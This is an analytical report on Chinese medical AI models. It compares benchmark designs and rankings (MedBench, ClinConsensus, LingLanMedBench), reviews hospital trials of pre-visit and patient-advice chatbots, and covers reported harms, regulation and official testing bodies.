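*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an older comparison, was less favourable to specialised models. It tested ten medical language models against the models they were adapted from. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. Those models were made mainly by further pretraining on public biomedical text, before developers used reinforcement learning as heavily as Baichuan does now. The result is still evidence that training on more medical text doesn't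 guarantee a better medical model.

### Baichuan-M3 among the leading models

M3 is the best example of a specialised model beating general ones. When Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models on ClinConsensus, it came second to GPT-5.2. On the hard part of HealthBench, *Baichuan-M3* reports scores of 44.4 for M3, 42.0 for GPT-5.2-High and 39.6 for AntAngelMed.

M3 scored higher than the other models overall in ClinConsensus, but it did not lead on every task. When the models had to extract information from records and similar text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.6%, Qwen3.5 Plus 27.2% and M3 26.0%. A hospital that wanted help with paperwork might therefore choose a general model.

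M3's result shows that a specialised model could compete with the best general models of early 2026 if it started from a strong base. M3 is large, so its result isn't evidence for small local models.

### A comparison that would settle the question

The question is difficult partly because developers and hospitals need different comparisons. To find out what medical training adds, a developer has to compare a model with the base model it was built from. A hospital wants the best model it can afford, so it should compare models with similar running costs, whatever their training.

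To answer the developer's question, both models should be the same size and equally able to reason and look up documents. A third version should receive an equal amount of extra training on non-medical material, because otherwise a gain might come from more training in reasoning rather than from the medical training. Two other sensible conditions, set by the 2024 comparison, are to find the best instructions for each model separately and to report statistical uncertainty. Warner and colleagues chose instructions for each benchmark, not for each model.

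All versions should answer the same cases. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often study a training method in isolation, with their own benchmarks and settings, which makes the gains hard to compare. The cases should be new and Chinese, include TCM, and require the model to question patients as well as read records.

Sixty cases would be too few to compare two models precisely. If one model passes and the other fails on a fifth of the cases, the margin of error on the difference between their pass rates is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 300 cases.

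To compare the models with physicians, researchers should recruit doctors who regularly treat the condition and let them examine the patient. An editor could rewrite every report in the same style and to the same length before the experts mark it, so that neat formatting doesn't raise the mark. The experts should also mark the safety of the prescription separately.

Such a trial would be expensive, but the simplest part, comparing an adapted model with its base, would cost very little. Every developer that adapts a general model already has the base model, and could run it on the same tests and publish both scores.

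## Why can scores from different tests not be compared?

A score of 60 on one medical benchmark can be a better result than 70 on another, because the two tests may use different questions, settings, graders and ways of averaging scores. The main Chinese benchmarks differ in all of these. When two models are scored on different tests, a reader therefore can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models.

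The table compares the text-only parts of four benchmarks: MedBench v4 (Ding and colleagues), its successor *MedBench v5*, ClinConsensus (Zheng and colleagues), and the TCM benchmark *LingLanMedBench*.

| | MedBench v4 | MedBench v5 | ClinConsensus | LingLanMedBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Samples from a collection of over 700,000 (all tracks) | 36 text tasks | 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each | 25,620 items in 13 subtasks |
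| Answer format | Multiple choice, extraction and free text | Multiple choice, extraction and free text | Free text | Multiple choice, missing words, extraction and free diagnosis |
| Length limit | 512 tokens | Not stated | In a separate settings package | 8,192 tokens |
| Grader | Answer key, Qwen2.5-72B for free text | Answer key, unnamed model judge | GPT-5.1 | Answer key and text matching |
| Averaging | Five abilities count equally | Tasks count equally | Cases count equally | Mean of 42 figures |
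| Models include | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 |
| Access | Answers stay on the server | No release described | 900 easy cases public, the rest on request | Examination questions public, other items previously unpublished |

### Length limits and reasoning effort

A limit of 512 tokens allows a few hundred Chinese characters. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same limit allows some models longer answers than others. In a ClinConsensus case, a 512-token limit would leave only about 17 tokens for each of the 30 criteria, so a model would probably miss many criteria it could meet in a longer answer.

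Token limits matter even more for models that reason at length, because the reasoning can use them up before the answer begins. *LingLanMedBench* set reasoning effort to medium for OpenAI's GPT models because they often exceeded even 8,192 tokens at high effort. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at high effort.

Ding and colleagues don't say whether their 512-token limit included reasoning. If it did, that might explain why the small model o4-mini came third on their text track, ahead of GPT-5, even though GPT-5 came first on the track with images. Running GPT-5 again with a higher limit would test this.

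MedBench v4 also capped the question and conversation history at 2,048 tokens. Yet some agents scored close to the maximum on tests of long conversations and documents. The cap may not have applied to agents, which would give them an advantage over plain models.

Benchmarks also differ in whether a long answer helps the score. In ClinConsensus, an answer can earn credit for each extra point it covers, while the rubrics in MedRealMM include length limits. Training a model to be thorough could therefore raise its score on ClinConsensus and lower it on MedRealMM.

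### How developers choose hard cases

To keep ClinConsensus difficult, Zheng and colleagues dropped the cases that DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled well. This lowers every model's score, but by different amounts.

Suppose models A and B each pass 60 of 100 cases, and their successes are unrelated. If the developers drop the 60 cases that A passed, A passes none of the remaining 40 and B passes about 24 (60%), even though the two models are equally good.

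The real effect is weaker because ClinConsensus tested newer versions of the three models. But a new version probably shares some of the old one's strengths, so the filter may have put the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 still came first, and might have had a larger lead without the filter. Testing all the models on the dropped cases as well would show how much difference the filter made.

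*LingLanMedBench* used the scores of the 14 models it tested to choose the 400 hardest items in each subtask. It calculates difficulty as the models' average shortfall plus half of a measure of their disagreement. Seven of the 14 are Qwen models, and an eighth, Baichuan-M2, was built on one. The items it counts as hard are therefore largely those that are hard for Qwen models.

The hard subset consists of questions that the stronger models, most of them related, got wrong, and this can badly distort a ranking. In one subtask, models chose a treatment principle from five options. The small OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest score of the 14 models on the full set (68.2%) but the highest on the hard subset (33.5%). Most of the others scored between 15% and 24% on the hard subset, around the 20% expected from guessing.

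### How each benchmark averages its results

MedBench v4 averages the tasks within each of five abilities, then averages the abilities. *MedBench v5* averages all 36 text tasks directly. Only two of its tasks concern safety and ethics, so they make up 5.6% of the overall score, but they would make up 20% under the older rule. Applying both rules to the published task scores gives different rankings:

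| Model | Tasks count equally | Abilities count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max-Preview | 68.7 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.2 | 66.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 67.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.4 | 67.0 |

When the same answers are scored under the older rule, Gemini overtakes Claude, GPT-5.5 rises from sixth to fourth, and GLM-5.1 falls from fifth to seventh. Neither rule is wrong, but a hospital that cares about safety might prefer the older one.

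The older rule also magnifies chance differences on a few questions. The scores on both safety tasks are all multiples of two thirds of a point, so each task probably has about 150 questions. With that many questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The average of the two tasks has a margin of about 5.5 points, which becomes 1.1 points in the overall score. That is larger than Gemini's lead over Claude under this rule, which is 0.5 points.

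### How the grader changes the score

Zheng and colleagues graded the same 11 models with both GPT-5.1 and their fine-tuned Qwen judge. The share of criteria marked as met differed between the two judges by an average of 8.7 percentage points per model. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.79, where 1 would mean the models were ranked in the same order.

Reports of how well a judge agrees with people are also hard to compare. MedBench v4 and MedBench v5 measured agreement differently, so v4's higher kappa (above 0.82 on some tasks, against 0.32) doesn't necessarily mean its judge is much more reliable. In v4, the judge and human raters used the same kind of five-point scale. MedBench v5 divided automatic scores from 0 to 100 into five equal bands and compared them with human ratings from 1 to 5. A judge that ranked answers correctly but gave systematically low scores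 would do badly on this comparison.

However, the automatic scores and human ratings in v5 also had a low rank correlation (0.26), which systematically low scores would not affect. The automatic scores therefore seem to be a weak guide to which answers people preferred.

### From first place to sixth

GPT-5.2 came first on ClinConsensus, while its successor GPT-5.5 came sixth of the nine leading general models on the text track of *MedBench v5*. Because these are different tests, the rankings do not show that OpenAI's models became worse at medicine or that competitors overtook them.

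The nine models' scores were within 3.3 points of each other, so sixth place means little. A single task accounts for about half of the 1.35-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max-Preview, which came second. In this task, models choose diagnoses from a list that may contain several correct options. GPT-5.5 scored 21.3 on it and Qwen scored 45.3. ClinConsensus has no questions of this kind. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the nine on the questions about safety regulations.

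Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao 2.0 Pro, were run on both tests, which allows a partial comparison. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by about 10 points on ClinConsensus, but GPT-5.5 was 1.2 points behind Gemini on v5. If Gemini had not changed between the tests, either GPT-5.5 is weaker than GPT-5.2 at this work or the tests give credit for different things. The second explanation seems more likely, but these results cannot confirm it. Running GPT-5.5 on ClinConsensus and GPT-5.2 on v5 would largely settle the question.

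Scores can be hard to compare even between two versions of the same benchmark. GPT-5 scored 54.9 on the ten datasets in MedBench v4's image track. The v5 image track keeps all ten by name, but GPT-5.5's scores on them, averaged under the v4 rule, come to only 48.7. A newer model is unlikely to be 6 points worse at the same tasks, so the questions, settings or grading have probably changed.

A similar problem affects the v5 consultation task that has the same name as *MedRealMM*, on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 swapped places. The images are supposed to matter in every case, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 81.9 on the v5 task and only 1.0 on reading text from images, which suggests that it could barely use the images. The v5 marking may have given credit for sensible general replies that ignored them.

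### Did agents make the models safer?

Ding and colleagues report an average safety and ethics score of 18.4 for language models on their own and 73.4 for agents built on the same models. They say both groups did the same tasks, and associate the higher score with the agents' safety checks, control of tools and step-by-step decisions. If that is right, a hospital could make a model much safer by putting it inside an agent.

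The description of the tasks doesn't support this. Ding and colleagues list two safety datasets, MedShield and MedDefend, for the agent track only, which use ethically sensitive requests and attempts to manipulate the agent. The text track has its own safety and ethics tasks. In v5, those are multiple-choice questions about regulations and medical ethics, and they were probably similar in v4.

The marking probably differed as well. MedBench v4 gives credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model chooses correctly in every shuffled version, so guessing earns almost nothing. An open-ended answer to a health question can omit critical risk details and still get 3 out of 5, or 60 out of 100. If the judge marked the agents' safety tasks in a similar way, a score of 73.4 would be much easier to reach on those tasks than on the multiple-choice questions.

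The results of *MedBench v5* suggest that the type of task matters a great deal. They include both multiple-choice safety questions and a separate test of resistance to attacks:

| Model | Multiple-choice safety and ethics | Resistance to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max-Preview | 56.3 | 80.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.0 | 80.0 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 49.3 | 60.7 |

All four did better at resisting attacks, by 11 to 37 points. Knowing the rules on reporting an adverse event is a different skill from refusing a malicious request. Some of the 55-point difference in v4 may still be a real benefit of agents. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to give the plain model and the agent the same requests and mark both sets of answers the same way.

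Safety makes up a fifth of a plain model's overall score in v4, so replacing the safety score of 18.4 with 73.4 would raise the average from 54.1 to 65.1, above the best plain model's actual score of 62.5.

### Private questions and outside checks

Keeping questions private makes contamination less likely, but it also makes mistakes, such as wrong reference answers, harder for outsiders to find and dispute.

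MedBench v4 keeps the answers on its server, limits how often developers can submit, and records which version of a model they tested. However, developers can download the questions, so a company could have doctors answer them and then train a model on those answers. Regularly replacing the test set makes this less useful, but a model's score could then rise because the new questions are easier.

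Zheng and colleagues have published 900 ClinConsensus cases with their rubrics and the scoring code. Researchers can request the other 1,600 cases and the reference answers for non-commercial work. This is a reasonable compromise, but the public cases are all from the easiest group. The 11 models averaged 28.5% on that group and about 24% overall, so a new model tested only on the public cases would score 4 or 5 points higher than it would on all the cases. Developers can also train on the public rubrics.

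### Companies that test their own market

ClinConsensus comes from Alibaba, and a developer's choices can help its own models without any intention to cheat. Zheng and colleagues used three competitors' models to identify and drop easy cases. If different cases are easy for Alibaba's Qwen models, more of those cases will have stayed in the test. Alibaba clearly didn't arrange an easy win, though, since its best Qwen model came fourth under the main judge.

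The drug company Tasly helped develop *LingLanMedBench*, and 23% of its items are about ready-made Chinese medicines. A commercial interest in these products could influence which facts the benchmark emphasizes, though there is no sign that it distorted the answers.

A more direct concern is that the benchmark tested Qwen3-32B on questions the model had generated itself. These questions cover basic TCM knowledge and ready-made medicines, and make up 46% of all items. Qwen3-32B tied for first place on single-choice questions about basic knowledge, slightly ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B. But it did not lead on ready-made medicines, so any advantage was probably small. Licensed practitioners also reviewed the questions.

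JD Health wrote *MedRealMM* with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the institution behind MedBench. Companies like JD Health have records of real consultations that academic groups lack, so excluding them would make tests less realistic. A better safeguard is to have someone else choose the final cases and run the models.

### What would make scores comparable

The most useful remedy is to include some of the same cases, called anchor items, in different tests. Suppose two tests share 200 cases. Model P scores 60 on the first test and model Q scores 70 on the second, but both score 50 on the shared cases. Most of the 10-point difference then probably comes from the tests. If each shared case is graded pass or fail, each model's score on the 200 cases has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences between models would remain uncertain. The shared cases would also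 need the same settings and grader in both tests, and would need to be replaced once they became widely known.

MedBench v5 makes a start towards comparable scores by including an extended set of CMB's written cases. But none of the models that Ding and colleagues list for v4 appears in v5, so there is no shared model against which to judge the newer scores.

Common reporting rules would take very little work. Every result should come with the exact model version, date, length limit, reasoning effort, judge and averaging rule. Zheng and colleagues come closest, having published their judge prompts and separate files for the model settings. Ding and colleagues also published examples of their judge's instructions, but v5 doesn't name its judge.

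Developers could also release the models' answers so that others could regrade them with a different judge or a panel of physicians. The list of released ClinConsensus material doesn't include these answers. Releasing them for the 900 public cases would reveal little about the private ones.

Confidence intervals would stop readers from treating tiny differences as real, but they can't correct for a biased grader or an unfair choice of cases. Ding and colleagues ran every item three times and planned to report the standard deviation, which shows how much a model's answers vary between runs but not how much its score would change with a different sample of cases. The choice of sample is usually the larger source of uncertainty.

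Qing He and colleagues presented another benchmark, MLB, at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a set of tests based on clinical situations and Chinese clinical sources, and validated by physicians. This should make it more relevant to practice than an examination, but its scores will be no easier to compare with those from other tests unless the tests share cases or evaluate the same models.

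LiveMedBench (2026) takes about 2,800 cases from public medical forums, according to *MedRealMM*. Because the forums are public, outsiders can in principle check the source, but developers can also collect the cases as training data. A language model writes the rubrics for grading each case, and physicians do limited checking. This makes it cheaper to add cases but leaves more room for grading errors. LiveMedBench leaves out discussions with images, so its results can't be compared directly with those of *MedRealMM*.

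Independent testing is the hardest remedy to arrange. MedBench is China's closest equivalent to a national testing service. A national pilot base for medical AI hosts it, and hospitals can use its results when buying a model. It is only partly independent, because companies help develop it and the Shanghai laboratory makes its own general models, the Intern series. A body without such ties could run every model on several benchmarks under one set of rules, as Warner and colleagues did with 61 models on mostly English tests. MedBench could take a smaller step now by running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best text model in v4, on the v5 questions.

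## What is known from use in hospitals and by the public?

Chinese hospitals, online platforms and health apps use language models on a large scale, but there is little evidence of how this affects patients' health. In randomised trials, using a language model shortened consultations in one setting, and led to fewer prescriptions and more tests in another. At least two of the main trials tested an OpenAI model, so they are weak evidence about the Chinese medical models with the highest test scores.

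### Who checks the output

Hospitals mostly use language models for preparation and paperwork. A chatbot takes the patient's history before the visit, or a program turns the consultation into a draft record, which the doctor corrects and signs. The record-writing component at West China Hospital produced more than 1.1 million records in 2025, according to China Daily. The hospital estimates that this saved 300,000 hours, which works out to about 16 minutes per record. That is plausible for a long inpatient record, but many outpatient visits don't last that long.

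Doctors also make the final decision when they use models for decision support. Med-Go, developed by doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital, now runs in 46 community health centres in the Pudong district and more than 30 large hospitals elsewhere. If its recommendation differs from a physician's judgment, the physician decides. Many doctors also use general models on their own initiative. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* cites a survey in which 64.3% of general practitioners in Zhejiang province said they actively used DeepSeek.

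On online platforms, patients use the model before they reach a doctor. The company Future Doctor uses an AI for the first interview, then refers patients with common illnesses to its own online doctors and harder cases to hospital specialists. Its founder, Wang Shirui, told 杨 that a human doctor reviews all AI output and bears the final responsibility. The company delivered 2.3 million consultations and other services this way in a year, so the value of the review depends on how long doctors spend on each one.

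It is less clear who checks the output in small clinics and pharmacies. More than 1,000 primary care institutions use Dajing's TCM system, which proposes a prescription and then checks it. Another company, Haoyisheng Cloud Medical, says its model serves about 10,000 clinics and more than 3,000 active pharmacies, and that the pharmacies generate over 10,000 prescriptions a day, which is only about three per pharmacy. A doctor is supposed to write each one, but the company's general manager did not explain to 杨 how this works.

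Doctors' AI avatars are chatbots that imitate how a particular doctor answers questions. Economic Daily's *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* (2026) describes two kinds. The first, developed by a Tsinghua University team, is meant for use in clinics alongside the real doctor. Nearly 200 doctors have built one, and nine hospitals are testing the system. The second answers questions from the public on Ant's Afu app, where more than 2,000 doctors have avatars. Ant says these give only general health information and do not diagnose or treat.

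A doctor can't check everything that a popular avatar writes. Mao Hongjing, a sleep specialist in Hangzhou, told the newspaper that his avatar had served 3.68 million people in a year, or about 10,000 a day. Spending one minute on each person would take him 168 hours a day. The avatar sends its conversations to his workstation, but users may reasonably assume that a famous doctor's name means more supervision than this.

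Consumer apps usually leave it to the user to check answers. Guangming Daily's *AI热潮下医患问诊之变与辨* (2026) reports that one health app lets users ask a doctor from a top-grade hospital to review an answer, and that 15% of users did so in tests. Apps are also taking on harder tasks. In November 2026, Ant's app Afu began offering suggestions over live video. When Yicai Global tried the feature, Afu asked follow-up questions about a skin problem (*Ant’s AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos*, 2026).

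### Why high scores seldom lead to routine use

Models that do well on benchmarks are still rarely used in the daily work of clinics and wards, according to 林. Chen Xiuyuan, a thoracic surgeon at Peking University People's Hospital, thinks the main obstacle is management. Hospitals guard against mistakes by having several people check the same decision. If a hospital keeps all those checks after introducing a model, staff also have to review the model's work, so the model may add to their workload. Before dropping any checks, the hospital has to know which errors the model will catch.

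Programs that write records from speech also require doctors to say aloud what they usually leave unsaid. Chen has found that some doctors adapt to this and others don't.

Long answers are another problem. Chen said that a doctor has the energy to read 400 or 500 characters, but an answer of several thousand is practically useless in a clinic. A 6,000-character answer would take 12 minutes to read at 500 characters a minute. Benchmarks such as ClinConsensus may be making this worse by rewarding thoroughness.

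Many hospitals also lack the computing power to run a large model for thousands of users at peak times. At East Hospital, some doctors hesitated to use Med-Go because it could take 20 to 40 seconds to respond. Adoption there also depended on whether the department head liked the technology, which benchmarks don't measure.

### A chatbot that prepares the visit

Few studies follow real patients. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* found 176 articles on clinical decision support and treatment planning. Nine were prospective, and two of those were randomised trials. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* cites an earlier review of 519 evaluations of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used real patient data.

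*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed hospital trial. The chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then sent the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis included 2,069 participants, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines at two hospitals in western China.

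| Average result | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the chatbot | 3.51 minutes | None |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 0.25 minutes | 0.07 minutes |
| Consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Usefulness of the report for coordinating care, rated by doctors (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

PreA saved the doctor about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%, after counting the doctor's reading time. Patients spent longer overall because using the chatbot took more time than it saved in the consultation. That seems worthwhile where doctors are scarce, and patients found communication easier. Staff help made no significant difference.

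The doctors' ratings are less impressive than they look, because the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, and almost any summary would have been more useful. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings.

Tao and colleagues also compared PreA's reports with the notes that the specialists wrote afterwards. The reports and notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. Disagreement on history, diagnosis and tests ranged from only 2.8% to 5.7%, and in the remaining cases the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. This was not an independent check, because the specialists had read PreA's report before seeing the patient. But there was no sign that they simply copied it, since a program could barely distinguish their notes from those in the control group.

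The trial did not follow patients to see whether the diagnoses were right or whether they recovered. It also can't show how PreA performs in a particular specialty, because its 2,069 participants were split among three groups and 24 disciplines, an average of about 29 per group in each discipline. Consultations became shorter in all four broad categories of disciplines, including paediatrics.

Before the trial, the team fine-tuned a version of PreA on 515 recorded conversations from clinics and community health centres and tested it on simulated patients. Experts rated its diagnoses 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the version without this training. The fine-tuned model had learned the habits of hurried doctors and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases. Real consultations are therefore risky to train on unless someone selects the good ones, though they make tests more realistic.

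### A chatbot that advises the patient

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tested what happens when patients get advice from a medical chatbot and their doctors get no report. For a month in mid-2025, at a large public hospital in Sichuan province, a random half of the patients who booked online with 117 participating doctors received a link to the chatbot. The analysis covers 11,666 visits. Patients with access used the chatbot before 17.1% of their visits.

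The chatbot qualified its advice on drugs much more often than its advice on tests. When it mentioned TCM, it added a caution 90.8% of the time and gave an unqualified recommendation only 3.8% of the time. For diagnostic tests, it gave an unqualified recommendation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to fear of liability among developers, who may be blamed for a harmful drug but are unlikely to be blamed for an unnecessary test.

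The doctors' decisions moved in the same direction:

| Outcome | Share of visits without access | Effect of offering access | Estimated effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

The last column comes from a standard calculation:

effect of use = effect of the offer / share of patients who used the chatbot because of the offer

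For prescriptions, this is 4.6/0.17, or 27 points. The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it, and the result applies only to the kind of patient who chooses to use a chatbot.

Fewer prescriptions may be good for patients, since Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe. But some of the omitted prescriptions may have been necessary, and some of the extra tests may have wasted money. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this difference could be due to chance, and those who did not return may have gone elsewhere.

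Patients with access to the Sichuan chatbot were also less satisfied and less willing to follow the doctor's advice, though this evidence is weaker than the prescription data because only 13% of patients answered the survey. PreA, by contrast, raised satisfaction. The most likely explanation is that PreA helped the doctor prepare, while the Sichuan chatbot gave patients a second opinion that the doctor had not seen.

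### Trials at the reception desk and in the community

In a 2024 trial by Wan and colleagues, having nurses at an outpatient reception desk work with a chatbot improved communication and patient satisfaction. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* that the trial analysed 2,164 patients and that six of 40 risky answers (15%) were not flagged. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Among the 28 reports they reviewed, El Arab and colleagues found no study of who is held accountable, or how patients get redress, after an AI error.

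Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested a chatbot outside hospitals with 2,113 people in 11 provinces, 59% of them rural. Half watched short lessons on how to talk to the chatbot before using it. The lessons raised a score for awareness of one's own health needs from 2.34 to 2.95. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether it is better than ordinary care. The researchers had wanted to compare the two, but there were too few primary care doctors, and those available were reluctant to be recorded.

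The team also reports that all of the chatbot's answers were safe and free of invented content. A perfect result over more than 20,000 conversational turns is hard to believe, because the best models in Baichuan's own tests made false claims about 2% of the time. The checks were probably too lax to find the errors.

### Reported harm

The best-documented case of harm involves a three-year-old boy in Zhejiang with a history of asthma. In August 2026 his mother typed words such as "allergy", "asthma" and "cough" into an AI app, which diagnosed an acute asthma attack. She then refused the chest X-ray that a doctor recommended. Two days later the boy was in hospital with severe pneumonia. A test that scores only the model's diagnosis would miss part of what went wrong, because the mother's list of symptoms already pointed to asthma and she trusted the model over the doctor's correct advice.

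Guangming Daily also quotes Chen Sijiao, a professor at China Medical University, on three patients who relied on AI. They mistook a heart attack for nerve pain, a child's dangerous bloodstream infection for an ordinary viral rash, and an early melanoma for a harmless mole.

A wrong answer can also take up doctors' time without injuring anyone. In July 2026 a man with a head wound came to an emergency department in Jiangsu province. His CT scan showed no bleeding in the skull, but ByteDance's chatbot Doubao told him that it did and that the doctor was probably mistaken. The radiology report mentioned a "high-density shadow", which can mean a harmless calcification or a bleed. The doctor had to call in a neurosurgeon and spent half an hour on the case, three times as long as usual, according to the ifeng feature *“医生，豆包说你诊断错了”* (2026).

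Some outcomes have been good. A man in Wuhan uploaded his mother's laboratory results, and the AI flagged one value as critical, so he consulted doctors that night. A woman whose stomach pain had puzzled several surgeons was referred to a psychiatrist after DeepSeek suggested that the cause might be psychological.

Such stories show what can happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended uneventfully. The closest thing to a measured rate for a consumer app comes from the optional doctor's review, where doctors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. That figure is also a poor guide, because users chose which answers to submit and doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Some disagreements may also be trivial.

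A very low error rate would still matter at this scale. If an app answers 20 million questions a day and one answer in 100,000 leads to serious harm, 200 people are seriously harmed each day. Nobody has measured the real rate, and a sample of a few thousand answers would probably contain no such case. To measure it, a company would have to link its conversations to hospital records and look for users who were later admitted with a condition the app had missed.

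### What the rules forbid

The clearest limits are in the rules for supervising online medical care that the National Health Commission and the TCM administration issued in 2022. Under these rules, AI software may not replace a doctor in providing treatment, and the treating doctor must write the prescription personally. The rules expressly forbid prescriptions that AI generates automatically. Economic Daily confirmed in November 2026 that this ban still applied and that an avatar's output could serve only as a reference for the doctor.

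These rules apply to medical institutions that treat patients online. An app that calls its answers health information is probably outside most of them, though users may not distinguish that information from a diagnosis. Medical device law has a similar gap. In 2021, guidance from China's drug and device regulator excluded software that works from patients' own descriptions or the conclusions of test reports, and most health chatbots work this way.

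In November 2024 the National Health Commission and two other agencies published a reference list of 84 possible uses of AI in health care, including pre-visit interviews, record writing and decision support for general practitioners. Matching one of these uses does not give a product official approval.

National guidelines issued in November 2025 call for widespread use of AI in primary care, specialist decision support and patient services by 2027, and for nearly all primary care institutions to have AI assistance by 2030. A health centre could meet the 2030 target by installing a system that its doctors rarely use.

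None of these documents appears to require evidence from each specialty or from multi-turn consultations. They regulate who makes the decision more than how well the model performs, which is reasonable only if the doctor has the time and information to notice a mistake. No detailed rules yet set out how the doctor, hospital and developer should share liability when an avatar gives bad advice. The developers of Tsinghua's avatars measure how often doctors accept or edit their suggestions, but acknowledge that the system still needs testing on large amounts of real clinical data.

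### The official testing bodies

The national pilot base for medical AI is meant to supply some of the missing evidence. It has branches in Beijing, Guangdong and Zhejiang, which give developers access to data, computing power and hospitals willing to try their products. The Zhejiang branch opened in December 2025 and has the most ambitious testing programme. Until then, hospitals and companies each used their own standards, and regulators had no common test to support their decisions, according to Zhejiang Daily's *从实验室到诊室，医学AI要过几道关* (2026).

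The branch's test system, MedAIBench, had evaluated 67 models by August 2026. It draws on nearly 300 experts from 64 specialties, or fewer than five per specialty on average. It has 22 test sets, so most specialties can't have their own. MedAIBench is also not fully independent, because the branch offers other organisations access to a medical model developed with Ant.

Companies are normally involved in these bases. The state telecoms company China Unicom announced in June 2026 that it runs the Beijing branch under the guidance of the health authorities. The branches mostly publicise how many people they have reached. Beijing Children's Hospital says its AI paediatrician has served more than 10,000 children and diagnoses more accurately than some doctors, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *北京AI赋能医疗领域取得多项突破* (2026), but the report doesn't include the test behind the accuracy claim.

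A TCM system in Guangdong that reproduces a famous dermatologist's methods diagnoses its core diseases with over 95% accuracy, according to 今晚在线's *国家人工智能应用中试基地医疗领域落地广东，已形成84个垂类模型* (2026). If accuracy was judged against the dermatologist's own diagnoses, the figure measures only how well the system imitates him.

### Access now or evidence first

The case for early use is strongest where there are few doctors. Fan Haining, who heads Qinghai University's affiliated hospital, described herders who ride motorcycles for more than ten hours in winter to reach a clinic. An avatar that answers a minor question saves them the journey. China has 2.77 general practitioners per 10,000 people, and *More than Decision Support* (2026) notes that patients often have no continuous source of advice between hospital visits. Without a chatbot, these people may get no advice at all, so it is unfair to compare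 the chatbot with a good specialist.

The opposing argument is that errors are most dangerous in these places. A patient in Shanghai who gets a doubtful answer can see a doctor the same day, but a herder whom the chatbot wrongly reassures may stay at home with a heart attack. If the results with simulated patients carry over to real ones, the model is also likely to do worse with people who struggle to describe their symptoms.

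The trials also give some reason to doubt that the benefits reach those who need them most. In Sichuan, younger and employed patients were more likely to use the chatbot. In the community trial, the lessons raised health awareness by 0.53 points among rural participants and 0.73 among urban ones. During an earlier pilot in mountainous areas, only four of ten people completed a consultation, mainly because of poor connections. The team later found a way around this problem.

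The amount of evidence required should depend on what happens when the model is wrong. If it leaves something out of a pre-visit history, the specialist can still ask, so the trial of PreA is a reasonable basis for wider use in similar hospitals. But if an app tells someone with chest pain to rest, nobody is there to correct it. Before promoting an app as a substitute for seeing a doctor, its developer should have to show that it reliably recognises emergencies in conversations with people like its users.

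Health authorities can also collect the missing evidence during early use if they plan for it. A province that intends to give a chatbot to all its township clinics could introduce it in random order over a year and compare emergency admissions and late diagnoses among patients of clinics that already have it with those among patients of clinics still waiting. Every clinic would have the chatbot by the end of the year, and the study could use records that hospitals already keep.
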